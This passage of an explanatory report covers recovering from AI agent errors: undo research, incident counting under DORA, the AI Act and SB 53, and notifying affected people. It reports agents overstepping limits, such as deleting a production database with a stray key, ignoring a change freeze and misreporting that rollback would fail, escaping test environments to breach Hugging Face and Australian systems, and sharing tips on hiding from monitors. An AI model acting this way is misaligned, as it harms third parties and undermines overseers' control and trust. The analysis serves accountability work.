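But many of the people who traded with Knight could not have known that anything was wrong. Someone who bought shares from Knight at 9:35 might have resold them at 9:40, and cancelling the first trade would have left that person owing shares they no longer had. If firms could cancel mistaken trades, they would also have less reason to prevent them. The SEC's choice seems right, though it relied on thresholds the exchanges had already set.

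The refund shop is in Knight's position, since its own document caused the wrong payments and its customers had no reason to doubt them. It could adopt a similar rule in advance, such as promising not to reclaim amounts under $100 or reopen refunds after 30 days. Customers would then know when they could safely spend the money. A fixed limit produces some odd results, as it did for the person who sold at $17, and the shop would occasionally have to write off a refund it could easily have recovered.

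### Research on undo for agents

Few agent systems can undo much of what they do. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback. Fewer still could undo an effect outside the system, such as a payment.

Several newer systems apply the saga method. *SagaLLM* (2025) has a language model plan the compensating steps in advance and tracks which steps depend on which. STRATUS, as *POLAR* (2026) describes it, has a separate undo agent that keeps a stack of the actions taken and reverses them if needed.

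*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026) moves recovery out of the agent and into ordinary software. The software logs every tool call. When a call fails, the software retries it, then looks for an alternative, and finally works back through the log and runs the compensating steps. On simulated airline customer service tasks, 97% of runs succeeded with RAC, compared with 82% for a plain agent. Runs in which the agent declined the task and left nothing to clean up also counted as successes. SagaLLM matched RAC on these tasks.

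A harder test required an agent to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC did this in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one and the plain agent in none. With a more capable model, all three systems failed every time. Three runs are too few for a reliable comparison, since a system that succeeds in two of three could have a true success rate from about 10% to 99%. Perera and colleagues had to modify SagaLLM to make it run, so the original might have done better.

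An undo system can also run compensating steps when none are needed. In one test that had no solution, SagaLLM kept making new plans and ran about 34,000 such steps. At the shop, each one could have been a payment or an email.

Another risk with RAC is that it treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating step for it. Waghmare and Sufi's system instead treats an unknown tool as irreversible, which is safer but requires human approval more often. The refund agent uses only a few tools, so the shop could avoid the guesswork by having programmers write and test each compensating step.

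*NaSh* (2025) proposes that each tool supply an undo routine and a deadline for using it. If the shop can cancel a payment within 30 minutes and a parcel within two hours, it has only 30 minutes to fully undo a task that includes both.

The agent that caused the damage is a poor choice to repair it. Vanlightly recounts how a coding agent didn't notice that it had failed to create a folder, and destroyed a user's files by trying to move them there. When the user asked for the files back, the agent searched for the nonexistent folder. The agent that ignored a freeze on changes in July 2025 told the user that rolling back the deleted database would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that the user ignored this and recovered the data. Knight's staff made a similar mistake when they tried to repair a system they didn't yet understand. The shop should therefore put its restored agent through the restart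 tests and let separate software make the corrections.

### The database deletion of April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a password problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access key it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume turned out to hold both the live data and its backups.

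The newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database but were still in the payment system, which kept billing them. In effect, the payment company and the email services had kept an append-only log that the agent couldn't reach.

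Railway recovered PocketOS's missing data by Monday, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made backups look unavailable when they weren't. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy the data came from. Recovery depended on a copy the agent couldn't reach and on Railway's staff finding it, and PocketOS controlled neither.

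Public attention may have helped too. Eleven days earlier, antjanlaban (2026) had reported in *Postgres volume lost* deleting the wrong volume with the same command. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). The two cases may have differed technically, so they don't prove that publicity caused the different outcomes.

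Railway already had a safeguard that would have made the deletion easy to undo. When a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing the data, but commands sent by software skipped the wait. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the delay now covers both.

A delay like this protects data only if someone notices the deletion in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but if an agent deletes a volume at 6 pm on a Friday and nobody looks until 8 am on Monday, 62 hours have passed and the data is gone. The refund shop should likewise base each undo window on how long it takes to detect a fault. Even a full recovery on Monday could not help the people who were at a rental desk on Saturday without a booking.

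## Telling regulators and affected people

The refund shop now knows which customers its agent treated wrongly and how to repay them. It still has to tell them, and some businesses would also have to tell a regulator. A report to a regulator usually starts with the number of incidents, which is hard to determine here. The 4,000 wrong decisions could count as one incident, because one document caused nearly all of them, or as 4,000, because each involved a different customer. Or there could be no reportable incidents, if the rules cover only serious harm and no single $40 refund is serious.

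### Why the count matters

Public databases already count the same events differently. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* covers the whole attack on Hugging Face under one number. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has two entries a week apart that seem to describe the same episode, so anyone adding up its entries would count the attack twice. The first is OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). The second, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), adds four more platforms.

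In November 2026, California sued OpenAI and alleged that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI's disclosure page had described 19 incidents. The state may be counting individual occurrences that OpenAI groups into one incident, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI left any out. For example, OpenAI found 27 work summaries in which a model had written instructions to ignore its developers, and it described them all in one report.

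How incidents are counted can also determine whether a law applies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, defines a catastrophic risk partly as a risk of more than $1 billion in damage "arising from a single incident". If one fault caused 10,000 copies of an agent to do $150,000 of damage each, the $1.5 billion total would exceed that threshold if the failures counted as one incident, but not if each counted separately.

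### Financial rules that group by cause

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, defines a technology incident as "a single event or a series of linked events". A bank whose agent made 4,000 errors in one day because of one fault would therefore normally have one incident to assess.

A firm must report "major" incidents to its regulator. Broadly, an incident is major if it affects critical services and either involves a malicious break-in or passes at least two thresholds. These thresholds include affecting more than 10% of the clients who use the service and costing more than €100,000.

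A fault that keeps coming back could stay below these thresholds every time. Delegated Regulation 2024/1772, which contains the detailed rules, therefore treats several smaller incidents as one major incident if they meet three conditions:

1. They happened at least twice within six months.
2. They have the same apparent root cause.
3. Together, they meet the test for a major incident.

Suppose a faulty document makes a bank's agent mishandle 6% of clients in February and a different 6% in May, costing €60,000 each time. Neither episode passes a threshold on its own, but together they affect 12% of clients and cost €120,000, so the bank must report them as a major incident if the service is critical. Firms must check for such patterns every month, although the smallest are exempt.

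A bank has some freedom in how it describes a cause. The February and May incidents stay separate if it records their causes as "wrong return period" and "wrong fee table", but they belong together if it records both as "nobody tested the policy document". DORA also covers incidents that compromise the security of a firm's systems, and it is debatable whether an agent that correctly follows a mistaken document has done that.

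Under the UK Financial Conduct Authority's complaints rules, firms decide complaints one at a time (DISP 1.4), but they must also take reasonable steps to find and fix recurring problems (DISP 1.3). For example, they can analyse complaints for common root causes, consider whether those causes affect other products, and correct them where reasonable.

Under the accompanying guidance, a firm that finds a systemic problem should also consider whether to offer people who never complained redress or a proper chance to claim it. If the refund shop were a British financial firm, this would be the strongest reason to write to all 1,800 wrongly refused customers rather than only the 90 who appealed. However, the word "consider" leaves a lot to the firm's judgement.

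### Reporting laws for AI

AI-specific laws mostly start from the severity of the harm. The table shows the main duties as of December 2026.

| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | Depends on high-risk rules that the EU has postponed |
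| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The same kinds of serious incident | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
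| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Similar safety incidents | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, came into force in July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for others to 2 August 2028. Article 73 relies on the definition of a high-risk system, so it probably has little practical effect until those dates. The postponement does not cover Article 55.

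Article 55 gives no number of days for reporting, although *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) attributes deadlines of 15 days and two days to it. The deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. The code sets two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It also lets a company add similar serious incidents to the same report if they follow while the company is still reporting the first.

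None of these laws would require the refund shop to report anything. It doesn't develop frontier models, and refusing refunds on its own goods isn't a high-risk use under the AI Act. The laws also apply poorly to OpenAI's 2026 incidents. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events".

That is probably right for the posts on the German wiki, which injured nobody. The closest category in SB 53 is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and some of the agents swapped tips on hiding from human monitors. But the deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and a company could reasonably argue that cheating on research questions doesn't.

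The position in Europe is no clearer. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the code has deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that it is unclear whether a wiki full of agents' posts counts as either. The European Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when it received it.

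### Whom OpenAI notified

Without a clear legal rule, OpenAI set its own for when to notify organisations. According to Zahn, it notifies an organisation if a model bypassed the organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its systems. When it isn't clear whether the data was meant to be public, OpenAI says it leans towards sending a notice. By 26 September 2026, it had notified more than 100 organisations.

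OpenAI sends the notices as it finds cases. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company started with cases where its models had harmed a website, such as by bypassing security or disrupting services. The same update disclosed 53 instances of agents uploading user-supplied images to image-hosting sites under unlisted links. OpenAI was working with the sites to remove the images.

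A notice doesn't necessarily mean that an agent broke in. The Australian cases show how much they can differ. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reproduces OpenAI's account of the first four:

| Organisation | What OpenAI's agents did |
|---|---|
| Services Australia | Got into a non-public part of a Medicare statistics service, ran commands, wrote files, and took internal files and credentials |
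| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics and settings |
| NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Used a public mapping tool, which also returned settings and logs |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded statistics that seem to have been public, and failed to bypass access controls |

OpenAI found no access to individual patients' records or to crime records. A strict threshold for notification might have left out the fourth organisation, and perhaps the third. OpenAI told both anyway, which let them check its account against their own logs.

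The notices were slow, though. The agents accessed the sites in June. OpenAI found the activity in a log review in mid-August and notified the organisations between 10 and 24 September, roughly four to six weeks later. According to Gibson, the news reached the authorities through a general email address.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, and conceded that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. Anthropic told the same hearing that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

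### The wiki and OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face a day after it connected its agents to the break-in, but it took much longer to disclose the agents' edits to the wiki. The agents made their first successful edit on 24 May. SiliconANGLE reports that visitors from OpenAI's network, who browsed as a person would, first appeared on 21 June, and the agents stopped editing the next day. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the episode on 5 September, 76 days after the first of those visits and only after outside researchers and Reuters had reported it.

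The researchers took the visits as evidence that OpenAI's staff had found the activity and shut it down. Nolan also relays Reuters' report that unnamed employees had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which doesn't fully answer the claim about executives. The company did not say in its statement when it had learned of the posts.

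OpenAI explained that it had treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident, which has an established disclosure process, and the wiki case as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. It had usually reported misalignment in research papers and the documents that accompany new models. This may well be how the company worked, but the wiki's moderators had to delete the posts either way.

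OpenAI had promised a framework for such cases within weeks, and on 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports. Fried and Sabin (2026) describe how the framework works in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety staff then put it on one of three tracks. Cases ready for disclosure become public within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations take longer. Employees who think an incident should be public but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

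Complex cases that involve other organisations will generally go on the slowest track. The wiki and the Australian websites could both have gone on that track, so the framework might not have made either case public sooner. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but it doesn't have to. The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI's staff decide which track each case goes on.

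### Congress and the companies' replies

Members of Congress have had trouble getting a full count from either company. After the Hugging Face attack, Democratic representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. According to Nolan, Ryan later wrote that OpenAI had refused to answer.

Casar also wrote to Anthropic on 10 August about the three incidents it had disclosed in July. Anthropic replied on 24 August, and Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" in a second letter. Anthropic had not released the logs, and it had not said how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its permitted environment, or whether it had told anyone affected. Casar also asked whether there had been any incidents besides those three. Anthropic found a fourth in August.

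Anthropic argued in its reply, as Casar quotes it, that the safeguards on its public products "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". Casar objected that nobody outside the company could test this without the logs. Anthropic did describe follow-up experiments and agree to an independent review by METR.

A company can report the number of incidents it found, its definition of an incident and the period it searched without releasing its logs. Those three facts would have answered much of Casar's letter. Releasing every log would be risky, because logs of a successful attack can contain working attack methods and other people's passwords.

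### Early notice or a full account

An early notice lets people protect themselves, but it may reach many who aren't affected and leave out some who are. A later one can be accurate, but the harm may have grown in the meantime. For each group of people, the choice depends on how likely they are to be affected and what they could do with the warning:

**notify now if p × H > (1 − p) × C**

Here p is the chance that a recipient is affected, H is what an affected person gains by hearing now rather than later, and C is the harm done by worrying or bothering someone who isn't affected.

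Suppose the shop's agent refused 16,000 requests in the eight hours, and the faulty document caused 1,800 of those refusals, or about 11%. Hearing a day sooner might be worth $2 to someone who will get the refund anyway, and a needless notice might cost 50 cents in calls and lost trust. On average, each notice would then gain about 23 cents and cost 44 cents, so the shop should wait. Waiting loses little because the shop can rerun all 80,000 requests in about seven hours. If the customer needs the money to replace a blood-pressure monitor and an earlier notice is worth $50, the average gain is more than $5, and the shop should write at once.

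The case for early notice was much stronger for Services Australia. OpenAI could identify the organisation from its logs, so p was close to 1, and agents had taken credentials that could remain usable until somebody changed them. OpenAI still didn't know how many other organisations its agents had reached, but Services Australia didn't need that number to change its passwords. OpenAI may have needed some time to establish what the agents took, but that would justify a delay of a few days more easily than one of four weeks.

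Telling the affected organisation is a separate decision from telling the public. Publishing details of a security flaw before it is fixed can help attackers, which is a good reason to delay a blog post but not a private warning.

Many reporting rules avoid the choice by requiring several reports. Under DORA, a firm sends a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An update follows within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of the update. OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face incident in stages. In a notice on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report while the review was still under way. It said in an update on 29 July that outside advisers were checking the effects on other organisations, and it published the full report on 26 August.

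Early figures are often wrong, as Anthropic's count of three incidents was. A first notice should therefore state which records the company has searched and when it will next report, so that a correction doesn't look like an admission that the company hid something.

### What to put in a group notice

If the shop reported to a regulator, it could report one incident and list how many decisions the agent made under the faulty document, how many were wrong and how much money they involved. This would avoid an argument over how many incidents to count. The shop should also explain how it found the wrong decisions and roughly how many it may have missed.

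Customers need less information than regulators, but it has to be about their own case. A notice to someone wrongly refused a refund could read: "On 3 March we refused your $40 refund because our system had the wrong return period for unopened electronics. This was our mistake. We have now paid you $45, including $5 for the delay. You don't need to do anything. If the refusal cost you more than this, reply to this message and a person will read it."

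Each notice should cover:

1. What happened, when, and what caused it, in terms the customer can check.
2. Whether it definitely affected this person or only may have.
3. What the shop has already done, and anything the person needs to do.
4. What the shop still doesn't know, and when it will write again.
5. How to reach someone who can change the decision.

"A technical error may have affected some customers" would fail on nearly all of these, because readers can't tell whether they need to act. The shop should write separately to the 1,800 customers it paid by mistake, mainly to tell them whether they can keep the money. People whom another agent refused because of a false fraud marker need a different letter, because they may never have dealt with the refund agent.

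The shop also has to make sure people receive the notice and believe it. Fraudsters send convincing messages about refunds, so the notice should never ask for a password or card number, and customers should be able to find the same message by logging in to their account. When the recipient is an organisation, the sender should find its security team and confirm that someone has read the warning, because an email to a general inbox may go unread for days while a stolen password still works.
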